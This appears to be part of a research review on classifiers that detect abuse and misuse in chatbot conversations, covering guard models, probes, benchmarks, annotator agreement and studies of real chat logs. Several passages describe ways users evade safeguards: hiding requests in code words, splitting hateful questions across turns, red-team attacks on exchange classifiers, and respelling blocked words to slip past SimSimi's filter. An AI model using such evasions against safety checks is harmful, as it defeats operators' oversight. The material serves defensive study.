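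Developers can also pay people to defeat a classifier. Researchers at Facebook published a method for this in 2019, called "build it, break it, fix it". *A New Dataset for Ethical Dialogue Generation in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Jang, Kim and Park, 2022) summarises it. The developers train a classifier, people look for abusive messages that it misses, and the developers add those messages to the training data and start again. This supplies examples that ordinary sampling would seldom find, but they are little guide to how often users write such messages, and they target the weaknesses of one classifier.

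Synthetic data is cheaper. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmful prompts about 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law. For harmful replies they used an older model, because newer ones refuse more often. Language models from three companies then assigned each text to one of 13 kinds of harm or marked it harmless, and the researchers kept a text only if at least two models agreed. This removed 4.8% of the specialised texts. They used different companies' models to avoid shared mistakes, but the models may still have learned from similar text. Synthetic prompts are also likely to be tidier than messages that angry users type on their phones.

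Developers also reuse one another's data. Choi and colleagues took some of their prompts from the public dataset Aegis 2.0. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset for 70.7% of the training examples for its guard model, LLaDA-Guard. A systematic labelling error in Aegis 2.0 could therefore appear in both models, and an operator who used one to check the other would not notice it.

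### Reading the whole conversation

The SimSimi classifier took only the chatbot's replies as input. When a user asked "You gay?" and the chatbot answered "I'm gay...", the classifier put the reply in the medium class, although its score was only 0.1. A classifier that also takes the question as input is more likely to recognise a plain answer. It can also catch the "yea-sayer" replies that Dinan and colleagues described, in which a chatbot agrees with a user's offensive statement.

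To build a classifier that takes context into account, a developer can join the earlier messages and the reply into a single text, mark who wrote each part, and train the classifier as usual. The raters must also read the whole conversation, because labels based on the reply alone contain no information about how the context affects its toxicity.

Jang and colleagues, also at TUNiB, built a dataset of conversations in which no single message reveals the abuse. Pairs of writers, one playing a malicious user and the other the chatbot, exchanged four to ten messages involving sexual harassment or hatred based on race, region, gender or age. The malicious user split a hateful question into several innocent-looking ones, appealed to the chatbot's sympathy, or kept asking until the original remark was far back in the conversation. According to the paper, the dataset has 4,452 conversations, but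 the counts for its four categories add up to 3,022.

Jang and colleagues used this data to train a chatbot rather than a classifier. Two workers tried the same 100 attacks on the chatbot before and after the training, and its defence improved by 42% on average. Jang and colleagues do not specify whether this means percentage points. The workers judged whether their own attacks had succeeded, so the result is only a rough indication. Some persistent attackers still succeeded against the retrained chatbot, and it performed poorly on hateful topics that were missing from the data. Jang and colleagues suggest adding a classifier to cover these gaps.

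Anthropic moved to classifiers that read the conversation to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a different kind of misuse from toxicity. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "exchange classifier" that judges Claude's reply together with the user's prompt. This matters because a user can ask for a reply in harmless-looking code words, which make sense only beside the prompt. A user could disguise slurs in the same way.

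In Anthropic's tests, hired attackers found two serious weaknesses in the exchange classifier in 226,000 attempts. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against an older pair of classifiers that read prompts and replies separately. At the older system's rate, 226,000 attempts would reveal about four weaknesses on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance. An improvement is plausible, but these counts are too small to prove it.

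A flag on a chatbot's reply or on a whole exchange is not enough to show that the user was at fault. An operator that keeps records on users therefore needs to judge each user's own messages separately.

### Guard models

Guard models are now the usual classifiers for chatbots built on large language models. Lek and colleagues list several families, including Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian, Nvidia's NemoGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. A guard model takes a user's prompt, alone or with the chatbot's reply, and returns a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". It can also name the category of harm, as defined in its policy.

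OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy written by the operator and a message, reply or whole chat to judge. It returns a decision and the reasoning behind it. The operator of a companion chatbot could write, for example, that sexual demands aimed at the character count as abuse but that swearing about a bad day does not. To change the rules later, the operator can edit the policy, whereas a supervised classifier would need new labels and training. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives advice on writing such policies. The larger version of the model has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single data-centre chip, and the smaller one has 21 billion and responds faster.

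This flexibility comes with some loss of accuracy. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, especially on complex risks. In its technical report, OpenAI says the larger model got every label right for 46.3% of the texts in an internal test with several policies at once. This score is low partly because a single wrong label makes the whole text count as wrong. If there were ten policies and the model made independent errors on 7% of the labels for each, it would get every label right for only 48% of the texts.

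The written reasoning seems useful for explaining a penalty to a user, but it may not be what caused the decision. Na tested a guard model from another developer that also writes out its reasoning. When the model wrote new reasoning for the same text, its verdict changed in only 2.5% of cases, and verdicts with longer reasoning were no more accurate. Na concludes that the reasoning may be largely an afterthought. Consistent verdicts could also mean that the model finds the same good reasons each time, but then one might expect the length of the reasoning to affect accuracy more.

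Lek and colleagues see a different weakness in guard models that learn only to predict a one-word verdict. Such a model can do well in training by relying on a few telltale phrases. In one of their examples, the phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdict, and moving it to another place in the sentence could reverse the decision. LLaDA-Guard instead calculates how probable the text itself would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, and compares the two:

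*s* = log *p*(text | unsafe) − log *p*(text | safe).

A positive score *s* means "unsafe". Because every word contributes to both probabilities, a single phrase should have less influence on the score. LLaDA-Guard's scores were more reliable than Qwen3Guard's, with a calibration error of 8.75% compared with 13.84%, but they were still far from perfect.

### Probes inside the chatbot's model

A guard model has to process text that the chatbot's own model has already processed. A probe avoids this duplication. As the chatbot's model works through a text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind multiplies each token's activations **x** by learned weights **w** and averages the results over all *n* tokens:

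*z* = (1/*n*) Σ **w** · **x**.

Developers train the weights on labelled examples with the same cross-entropy loss as before. Kramár and colleagues built probes for Gemini that cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that does the same job.

Averaging token scores works badly when a harmful passage sits inside a long text. If 10 tokens score +8 each and 990 score −1 each, the average is −0.91 and the text looks harmless. Kramár and colleagues got better results with a probe that computes a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest one, which in this example would be +8. The simple average missed 99% of cyberattack requests hidden in very long prompts, while the new probe missed 3%. Taking the highest value risks flagging harmless long texts, since they contain more passages that could score high.

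The companies that use probes have mostly been ones that run their own models, because an operator that rents a model through an online service usually cannot access its activations. The published results from Google and Anthropic concern weapons and hacking, so they do not show how well a probe would detect toxicity, which depends more on tone and on who is speaking to whom.

### Two-stage systems

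A two-stage system combines a classifier that needs little compute with a more accurate one that needs more. The first checks every message and passes only suspicious or doubtful ones to the second. A talk published by InfoQ describes such a system for chat messages at the delivery company DoorDash. The system first sets aside empty messages and common pleasantries. A small model then lets safe messages through, and a language model scores the rest separately for threats, profanity and sexual content. Separate scores let a company treat profanity differently from threats.

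In the system Cunningham and colleagues describe, the first classifier checks all the traffic, and about 10% goes on to the second. The first needs about a third as much compute as the second, so together they use about 43% (33% + 10%) of the compute the second would need to check all the traffic. A later version uses a probe for the first stage and flags only 0.05% of real traffic.

The first stage can raise many false alarms, because a flag there only triggers another check. It must miss few abusive messages, because the second stage checks only what the first one flags. In the earlier example, 900 of 100,000 messages were abusive. If the first stage catches 98% of the abusive messages and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, it passes on 882 abusive and 9,910 harmless messages. If the second stage then flags 92% of those abusive messages and 5% of those harmless ones, the system makes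 811 correct flags and about 496 false ones. Its precision is 62%, compared with 45% for the single classifier in that example, and its recall is the same, at 90%.

Kramár and colleagues' system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends everything in between to a language model. It made slightly fewer weighted errors than the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide, and it cost about a fiftieth as much to run. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model made the results worse, evidently because the probe was more accurate on prompts with very high or very low scores.

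OpenAI similarly uses small classifiers with high recall to pick out content on subjects such as self-harm, which a larger reasoning model then judges against a detailed policy. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power for this kind of reasoning. To avoid keeping users waiting, it sometimes runs the check while the conversation continues and intervenes afterwards if it finds a problem.

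### Checking a reply while it streams

Chatbots usually display a reply as they write it, so developers have tried several ways to check the reply before it is complete. A version of Qwen3Guard classifies the reply after every token, and *SentGuard* (2026) does so after every sentence. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a model that forecasts whether a reply will become harmful, so the system doesn't have to wait for harmful words to appear.

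ResponseGuard, the classifier that Na built, works sentence by sentence:

1. The chatbot finishes a sentence, and the system adds it to the reply so far.
2. ResponseGuard reads the user's request, any image and the reply so far, and returns the probability that the reply is harmful.
3. If the probability reaches the threshold, the system stops the reply. Otherwise the chatbot writes the next sentence.

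Each ResponseGuard check took 68 milliseconds on a single graphics card. The reasoning guard model that Na compared it with took about ten seconds per verdict, far too long to repeat after every sentence. With a threshold of 0.5, ResponseGuard interrupted 95.0% of harmful replies before they finished, and half of the interruptions came within the first 7% of the reply.

It also interrupted 28.5% of harmless replies. Repeated checking is probably part of the reason, because a ten-sentence reply gives the classifier ten chances to flag it wrongly. If the errors were independent, a false positive rate of 3.3% per check would be enough to interrupt 28.5% of such replies. On a service where 1% of replies are harmful, only about 3% of the interrupted replies would be harmful. Na chose this threshold to stop harmful replies early and notes that a real service would pick a stricter one, which would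 miss more harmful replies.

A two-stage system can help here too. When Na had ResponseGuard set aside the half of all cases in which its confidence was lowest, its error rate on the remaining text cases fell from 15.3% to 4.1%. The system could pause the reply while a slower model judges the cases set aside. Human review would take too long for that, but a person could decide later whether the exchange should count against the user.

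## Benchmark tests of classifiers

Developers usually compare classifiers on a benchmark, a fixed set of texts with known labels. Each classifier labels the texts, a program checks the results against the known labels, and the developers rank the classifiers by score. Because the texts are the same for every classifier, a large difference in scores probably reflects a real difference in how well they classify those texts.

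### The F1 score

The most common score is F1, which combines precision and recall. It is their harmonic mean, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. In a 2023 test on chatbot messages, OpenAI's moderation service had a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7%. The ordinary average of these is 48%, which sounds tolerable for a service that missed almost nine in ten toxic messages. The F1 is much lower:

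2 × 0.843 × 0.117 / (0.843 + 0.117) = 0.21.

Researchers often multiply F1 by 100, so this would appear as 21.

F1 depends on the share of abusive texts because precision does. The classifier in the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, has an F1 of 60 if 0.9% of the messages are abusive and 94 if half of them are. A classifier that flags everything would score 67 on the half-abusive set. A benchmark can therefore show which of two classifiers is better on its own texts, but not how well either will do on a particular service, where the users, the slang and the share of abuse are different. Na likewise advises readers to treat the scores in the ResponseGuard study as relative comparisons, not as rates to expect in use.

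F1 also ignores the harmless messages that a classifier correctly lets through, so it does not measure what share of harmless messages the classifier blocks. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models that check a chatbot's reasoning as well as its reply, calls F1 a reliable indicator of correct judgment, but sensibly also reports the false positive rate and the share of missed items.

### ToxicChat

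Early toxicity benchmarks mostly used posts from social media. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether classifiers trained on such posts could handle messages to a chatbot. They took a random sample of the first messages that people sent to the online demo of the Vicuna chatbot between 30 March and 12 April 2023. Four of the researchers labelled the messages. To save work, they accepted 4,668 messages as harmless because the Perspective API gave them very low scores. In a trial, this shortcut missed one of 48 toxic messages. The finished benchmark has 10,166 messages, of which 7.10% are toxic.

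The table shows how four existing classifiers performed on the human-labelled part of the test set. The last two rows show results for RoBERTa, a small language model that the researchers trained on two different datasets.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 90.9% | 2.7% | 5.3 |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 11.6 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 84.3% | 11.7% | 20.6 |
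| ToxDectRoBERTa | 75.9% | 22.4% | 34.6 |
| RoBERTa trained on ConvAbuse | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6 |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1 |

Perspective was nearly always right when it flagged a message, but it missed 97% of the toxic ones. HateBERT flagged so many harmless messages that its precision fell below the 7.1% that random flagging would achieve.

Lin and colleagues attribute these results to the difference between social media and chatbots. People on social media mostly state their views, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a toxic request can look friendly. The training experiment supports this explanation. Of the six older datasets used for training, ConvAbuse, which also consists of messages to chatbots, gave the best results. Training on all six together gave an F1 of 42.7, lower than training on ConvAbuse alone. The model trained on ToxicChat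 had a further advantage, however, because its training and test messages came from the same two weeks and were labelled by the same four people.

Guard models have since done much better than the ready-made classifiers of 2023. Lek and colleagues tested 13 guard models on ToxicChat in 2026, and the next table shows results for eight of them. F1 uses a threshold of 0.5. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. The last column gives results on PHTest, a separate benchmark of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito".

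| Guard model | F1 on ToxicChat | AUPRC on ToxicChat | False positive rate on PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 77.6 | 84.5 | 12.1% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 76.8 | 82.0 | 19.7% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 72.8 | 78.8 | 26.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 70.6 | 83.8 | 23.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 69.0 | 90.5 | 23.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.0 | 57.9 | 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.2 | 56.0 | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 30.2 | 63.7 | 2.0% |

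A different classifier does best in each column. Qwen3Guard is best at scoring toxic messages above harmless ones, but a threshold of 0.5 evidently suits it badly on this data. An operator who can set the threshold using its own messages might prefer Qwen3Guard to LLaDA-Guard. ShieldGemma raises the fewest false alarms, probably because it flags very few messages.

A newer model in a family is not always better. Llama Guard 4 scored lower than Llama Guard 3 here and in *RealGuard* (2026), where their F1 scores for user requests were 65.5 and 68.8.

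The best F1 in the table is only about five points higher than RoBERTa's 2023 score, but RoBERTa was trained on ToxicChat. Lek and colleagues excluded ToxicChat from LLaDA-Guard's training data. Some other developers do not publish their training data, so their models may have been trained on messages in the benchmark, which has been public for three years.

Scores from different papers are not always comparable. Perspective's F1 on ToxicChat was 5.3 in Lin and colleagues' test but 28.5 in a 2026 test by Choi and colleagues. Lin and colleagues used a threshold of 0.7, and a lower threshold in the 2026 test could explain much of the gap. The two 2026 comparisons agree much more closely. WildGuard's F1 was 70.7 in one and 70.6 in the other, and Llama Guard 3's was 53.7 and 54.0.

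In both 2026 comparisons, the researchers' own model ranked first on ToxicChat. Developers can get this result without cheating, because they choose which rivals, settings and benchmarks to report. A ranking by someone without a competing model would be better evidence. Detection generally falls when users reword harmful requests, so a high score on plainly worded messages can overstate how well a classifier works in practice, whoever runs the test.

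### When false alarms must be rare

An operator that penalises users needs a low false positive rate, and F1 at a threshold of 0.5 is a poor guide to how a classifier performs at such a rate. Researchers can test this directly by raising the threshold until the classifier flags only 1% of harmless items, then counting how many harmful items it still catches.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, a study done at Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested a Llama model that they had trained to detect unsafe text. They compared its verdicts when it answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning first. Reasoning tended to make the verdicts more accurate. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the model caught an average of 40.0% of the harmful items without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. A developer choosing by accuracy would therefore have picked the version that caught fewer harmful items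 at that rate.

On ToxicChat, with reasoning and the ordinary threshold, the model caught 88.4% of the toxic messages and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. Its accuracy was 92.6%, about what a classifier would get by never flagging anything. As the researchers lowered the permitted false positive rate, the model's recall fell to 74.3% at a rate of 5%, 58.0% at 3% and 27.3% at 1%.

Reasoning had this effect because it pushed scores towards 0 and 1. In one case, the model gave a harmless message a 9% probability of being unsafe before reasoning and 99% afterwards. When false alarms score as high as real abuse, no threshold can separate them. Asking a model to state its confidence in words worked even less well, and on several test sets those scores detected no unsafe messages at the 1% limit. Combining the scores from the two versions kept much of each version's strengths.

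*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) found a similar gap in detection rate between two models with nearly the same average F1. LeanGuard, Na's small classifier, scored 82.90, and GuardReasoner-1B, which writes out its reasoning, scored 82.05. At a false positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard detected 44.8% of the harmful items and GuardReasoner-1B detected 10.1%.

If those rates held in the earlier example, with 900 abusive messages out of 100,000, each model would wrongly flag 991 harmless messages. LeanGuard would catch 403 of the 900 abusive messages and GuardReasoner 91, so about 29% of LeanGuard's flags would be correct, compared with 8% of GuardReasoner's. Neither model is precise enough for automatic bans, but the two would have looked interchangeable if compared only by F1.

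### Errors that fall unevenly

A classifier with a low average false positive rate can still have a high rate for some users. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw showed that a toxicity classifier gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". It had been trained on Wikipedia comments, and the word "gay" was much more common in the toxic ones than in the rest. A classifier with this fault can block the people whom hate speech rules are meant to protect.

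Dialect, like habitual slang, can cause a classifier to falsely flag the same user repeatedly. Sap and colleagues reported in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that classifiers labeled tweets in African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. The bias came partly from the labels, since annotators were less likely to call such a tweet offensive when the researchers had drawn their attention to its dialect.

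Classifiers also have difficulty with quotation and fiction. Using their test suite *HateCheck*, Röttger and colleagues (2021) found that classifiers often flagged messages that quoted hate speech to condemn it. Someone who asks a chatbot how to answer a bully may have to quote the bully, and a novelist may need an abusive character. Recent guard models still react strongly to isolated phrases, such as "credit card details" in the example from Lek and colleagues, who also tried it with a fictional cardholder.

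The false positive rates on PHTest measure the same weakness on a larger scale, because its prompts are harmless apart from their alarming words. In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) measured it with harmless Chinese-language questions about the law, such as whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime. Before Chen trained them for the task, one model flagged 85 of 238 harmless questions (35.7%) and another flagged 215 (90.3%). After training, the first model flagged only one (0.42%), and its accuracy on all 607 test questions was 98.85%.

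Because there were only 238 harmless questions, the true rate after training could plausibly be as high as 2.3%. The training also lowered the model's accuracy on a broader test of 2,100 Chinese safety questions, from 60.3% to 56.8%. Chen reversed this loss by mixing more general examples into the training. An operator that adapts a classifier to its own users should therefore retest it on the kinds of abuse missing from the new data.

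English benchmarks reveal little about errors in other languages. More than 99% of ToxicChat is in English, and so is the dataset that Choi and colleagues built. A classifier trained mostly on English will probably miss more slang and indirect insults in Korean, for example, but an English test cannot show how many. TRACE reports its English and Chinese results separately, so an operator can see any gap between those two languages. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model for one local language setting, uses the false positive rate as one of its main measures because false alarms had annoyed users and raised maintenance costs in practice.

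### How far annotators agree

All these scores are calculated as if the labels were correct, but people often disagree about toxicity. In a trial on 720 messages, the ToxicChat annotators agreed 96.11% of the time. But only 7.22% of the messages were toxic, so two people who each labeled that share toxic at random would agree 86.6% of the time. If the reported figure is the average for pairs of annotators, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.71.

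Agreement can be much lower among ordinary raters. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) report that a single rater's kappa with the majority of the other raters is 0.43 on Civil Comments, a large collection of news comments. Those raters saw each comment alone. Other researchers showed a new group of raters the comment that each reply was answering, and this group labelled 1.2% of the replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters. Context may not explain the whole gap, since the two groups were different people, but the gap is large enough to change which answers a benchmark counts as correct.

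Agreement is higher on narrower tasks. Chen's two annotators reached a kappa of 0.91 on the legal questions. Choi and colleagues report 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for replies, but they compared language models' labels with the same labels after experts had reviewed and corrected them. People who start from a proposed label tend to keep it, so these figures are probably higher than independent labelling would have produced. The experts were also among the paper's authors, and they checked only the financial texts, not the medical and legal ones.

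Random errors in training labels do surprisingly little harm. Na deliberately corrupted 30% of LeanGuard's training labels, and its average F1 fell only from 83.04 to 80.56. Random errors mostly cancel out over many examples, but a classifier can learn errors that follow a pattern, and a benchmark with the same errors will count the resulting mistakes as correct.

### Language models as labellers

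Yue and Vance found such a pattern in October 2026 when they tested language models as toxicity labellers. Many researchers have measured toxicity with the Perspective API, which stopped accepting new users in February 2026 and closes at the end of the year. Language models are the obvious replacement because they can label a million comments for much less than people would charge.

The study used 1,251,487 Civil Comments posts in 270,967 reply threads. Most comments had four raters, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic. By that standard, 7.6% of comments were toxic. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 classified every comment using the same question the raters were asked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and five open-weight models were also tested, most of them on a 5% sample. In that sample, Haiku classified 22% of comments as toxic and Sonnet 27%.

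The extra flags fell mainly on comments that address someone as "you". Among comments that the raters had judged harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. For a single human rater, the rates were 6% and 10%. The models' higher overall flag rates do not explain this difference. When Yue and Vance limited each model to as many flags as the raters had given, all seven still flagged harmless comments with four or more such words at least three times as often as those with none.

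Comments that say "you" might be ruder, so the researchers tested the effect of the word itself by editing comments. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but did not flag the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Across the sample, changing "you" to "they" in harmless comments with three second-person words lowered Haiku's flag rate by 13 percentage points. Changing "they" to "you" in harmless replies deep in a thread raised the rate from 9.8% to 14.6%. The raters could have missed some subtle hostility, but the pattern was just as strong in comments that no rater had objected to in any way.

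This bias can produce a false finding about how people behave. According to the raters, toxicity on the news sites fell by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply, but according to Haiku it rose by 0.93 points. Deeper replies address someone more often, so Haiku flagged more of them. Replacing "you" removed about two thirds of the distortion. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic increased the distortion, as did showing it the comment that each reply was answering.

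When all seven models flagged the same share of comments as the raters, Sonnet agreed best with the raters but distorted the trend most. A routine check of agreement with human labels would not have revealed this distortion, because the trend depends on where in the threads the wrong labels are, and kappa only measures how many there are.

The result matters for chatbots because users often address them as "you", both in abuse ("you're useless") and in ordinary requests. Yue and Vance also tested Haiku on 78,874 turns of conversation between people and chatbots. A "you" did not raise the false positive rate overall in these conversations, although Haiku flagged turns with three or more such words more often than turns with none. Haiku's bias on news comments therefore does not carry over directly to chatbot logs. Other models or kinds of chatbot conversation could give different results.

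Researchers can correct for a labeller's bias by also collecting some human labels. In Yue and Vance's method, a program picks comments for people to label, favouring those that could change the result most, and records each comment's chance of selection. The method then uses the differences between the human and predicted labels to correct the estimate for the whole collection. About a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend.

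## Studies of real chatbot logs

Researchers use logs of real conversations to estimate how often people abuse chatbots, what forms the abuse takes and when it starts. The results depend heavily on how researchers detect abuse and whose conversations they study.

### Two detectors on the same messages

Zeng and colleagues studied the English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats from the Vicuna demo and the model-comparison site Chatbot Arena. These 777,453 conversations took place with 25 models between April and August 2023 and contain 1,498,473 user messages.

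The first detector was a list of word patterns for hostility aimed at the model. It covered profanity, insults, threats, jailbreaks, sexual pressure, aggressive demands, identity-based hate and false claims of authority, such as pretending to work for OpenAI. The second detector used the labels from OpenAI's moderation service that came with the collection.

At least one detector flagged 4.96% of user messages. That figure includes all of OpenAI's categories, so an erotic story counts even if the user was polite to the chatbot. OpenAI's harassment and hate labels alone, which are a closer comparison to the phrase list, flagged 16,484 messages, about half as many as the list did. Few messages were flagged by both the labels and the list.

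The two detectors gave the same verdict on 97.21% of messages, but only because both left nearly everything unflagged. If they had flagged messages at random at the same rates, they would still have agreed on 96.83%. Correcting for this chance agreement gives the low kappa mentioned earlier:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.9721 − 0.9683) / (1 − 0.9683) = 0.12.

The detectors therefore achieved only 12% of the possible improvement over chance.

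### Correcting the count

Together the two detectors flagged 44,999 messages, or 3.00%, in this narrower comparison. To estimate how many were genuine, the researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judge samples against a written rubric. A message counted only if the user was speaking to the assistant in their own voice, which excluded quotations, fiction and role-play. The corrected total is the number of flags in each group multiplied by that group's precision, then added together.

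| Flagged by | Messages | Precision in the sample | Estimated genuine cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |
| Moderation labels only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| Total | 44,999 | | 13,470 |

Dividing 13,470 by the 1,498,473 messages gives the 0.90% used in the earlier example, with a 95% interval from 0.82% to 0.99%.

The phrase list's overall precision of 39.5% averages very different results by category: 82.4% for jailbreaks, 30.0% for insults and 11.5% for profanity. After correction, jailbreaks made up 0.35% of all messages, sexual pressure 0.32%, and profanity, insults and threats together about 0.13%. Adding the attacks that only the moderation labels caught raises that last figure to roughly 0.2%. A figure near 0.2% is therefore a better estimate than 0.90% of how often these users insulted or threatened the chatbot.

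The correction also depends on the accuracy of the language model's labels. One of the researchers relabelled 107 items without seeing the model's labels and agreed with them on 83% to 100% of items, depending on the task. But profanity was the only phrase-list category in this check, so nobody checked the labels for jailbreaks and sexual pressure, which account for most of the 0.90%.

Missed cases are a bigger problem. The same researcher read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four (13.8%, with a 95% interval from 5.5% to 30.6%). All four involved solicitation or pressure to role-play. If even 5.5% of unflagged messages contained mistreatment, that would be about 5% of all messages, several times the corrected rate. The 29 messages came from one small part of the collection, so they cannot support a new estimate, but they suggest that 0.90% is too low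 for mistreatment in this broad sense. OpenAI's service also missed most of the toxic messages in ToxicChat, which came from the same Vicuna demo.

### Users who arrive with abuse

The share of conversations with a harassment or hate label ranged from 0.54% for claude-1 to 7.21% for fastchat-t5-3b. To test whether some models provoke users far more than others, Zeng and colleagues separated each user's first message, written before the model had replied, from the later ones.

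The share of first messages labeled as harassment varied much more across models, from 0.20% to 7.03%, than the share of later messages, which ranged from 0.34% to 2.26%. Users copying the same opening prompts accounted for some of this gap, but after the researchers removed duplicates, the highest first-message rate was still 15 times the lowest. A model cannot provoke a message sent before its first reply, so most of the variation must come from who used each model and what they wanted from it.

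It is unclear from the data whether different people chose different models or the same people changed their prompts to suit the model. Chatbot Arena hides the model's identity from users in some sessions and not in others, and the collection does not separate the two. By the precision figures above, only about 13% of the harassment and hate labels were on messages aimed at the assistant, so the comparison is mostly about which models people ask for toxic content.

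A company whose abuse rate jumps after a forum discovers its chatbot, as Arca.live discovered Luda, should compare first messages before blaming the model.

### Early jailbreaks, later insults

Coercive messages, meaning jailbreaks, aggressive demands and false claims of authority, were most common at the start of conversations. The phrase list flagged 1.14% of first messages as coercive, 0.53% of second messages and 0.74% of twelfth messages. Profanity, insults, threats and hate rose from 0.84% of first messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages. They also rose within conversations that had at least twelve user messages, from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth, which suggests the rise wasn't just due to ruder users having longer conversations.

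The researchers think this happens because frustration builds up during a conversation, while users prepare jailbreaks in advance. This is plausible, but the flags are uncorrected, and most of those in the rising group are for profanity. Long erotic or violent stories also contain swearing, so some of the rise may come from fiction.

Users were hostile more often after a chatbot apologized than after its other replies. Among 721,020 pairs of a chatbot's reply and the user's next message, the phrase list flagged 3.16% of messages after an apology and 1.66% after other replies. After adjustment for refusals, reply length and position in the conversation, the odds of a hostile message were 1.56 times as high after an apology. With the harassment and hate labels instead of the phrase list, the ratio was 2.19. Users who are already hostile tend to stay hostile, and accounting for this lowered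 the ratios to 1.25 and 1.64.

In a sample of genuine apologies, 56.6% came with a refusal or no real answer. Zeng and colleagues suggest that people get annoyed when a chatbot apologises instead of fixing the problem, but they don't claim that this causes the hostility and say that only an experiment could show whether it does. Chatbots often apologise because something has gone wrong, and the mistake itself may anger the user. Models that apologised more also received less hostility overall, so the result is not a reason to stop chatbots from apologising.

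A pattern found in one site's chat logs may not hold in another's. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that prompts linked to negative feedback were slightly more toxic than other prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but found no significant difference in WildChat, which was collected from a different site.

### What people say to SimSimi

People use SimSimi mainly for small talk, unlike Chatbot Arena, which they visit to test models. *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform* (Song, Hong and colleagues, 2024) examined 6,254,261 English message pairs from 168,305 SimSimi users between 2019 and 2021. Each pair consists of a user's message and the chatbot's reply.

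Offensive language mostly took three forms: insults such as "You idiot!", hate speech, and sexually explicit language. The last was the most common, often in role-play that users started. The researchers also used keywords to find stretches of conversation on particular topics, and 47.9% of these were about sex, compared with 20.5% for small talk about SimSimi itself and 9.8% for food. The 47.9% is a share of stretches, not of messages, and not all talk about sex is abusive. The 561,878 stretches averaged 18.3 pairs each, or more than ten million pairs in total, so many pairs must belong to several stretches.

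The study has no overall abuse rate because nobody labelled the live messages for abuse. The closest figure is 5.1%, the share of messages that SimSimi answered with the stock refusal "I will not answer that sentence". This figure leaves out any abuse that SimSimi's filter missed.

After 26,930 of the 319,059 refusals in the logs (8.4%), one of the user's next three messages was nearly identical to the blocked one, as when "suck" became "sûck". In 73.55% of these cases, the chatbot then gave an ordinary answer. The researchers counted a message as a respelling if it differed from the original by fewer than three characters. This rule can wrongly match very short messages, since "sex" and "yes" differ by only two characters, and it misses users who reworded the whole sentence. Still, the logs contain clear examples of people working around a block within moments, and a filter that ignores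 spelling variants would record only the first attempt.

### A testing site and companion chatbots

Companion chatbots play a friend, partner or fictional character, and their users probably produce even more flagged content. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) extracted conversations with Replika, Character.AI, Chai and similar chatbots from over 30,000 screenshots that people posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's moderation service gave a score above 0.5 for harassment, violence, sexual content or self-harm at least once in 26.78% of these conversations. At least one detector flagged content in 6.82% of conversations in the Chatbot Arena and Vicuna data.

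Much of this gap may come from what people choose to post. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their screenshots over-represent extreme exchanges, and the screenshots of Luda have the same problem. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) partly avoids this problem by using chat sessions that users donated to researchers. It found romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0% of them and "risky and dark roleplay" in 30.7%. Donors are volunteers too, but these figures make it likely that sexual and violent fiction is an ordinary use of companion services, not a rare attack.

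Whether a violent message counts as harmful can depend on whether it is role-play. One user in the Reddit screenshots told a chatbot, "ok Ive murdered youre entire family". Chu and colleagues list this as a harmful, violent message, but the rubric of Zeng and colleagues would exclude it if it was role-play. A companion service has to decide in its labelling guideline how to treat role-play before it counts such messages against users.

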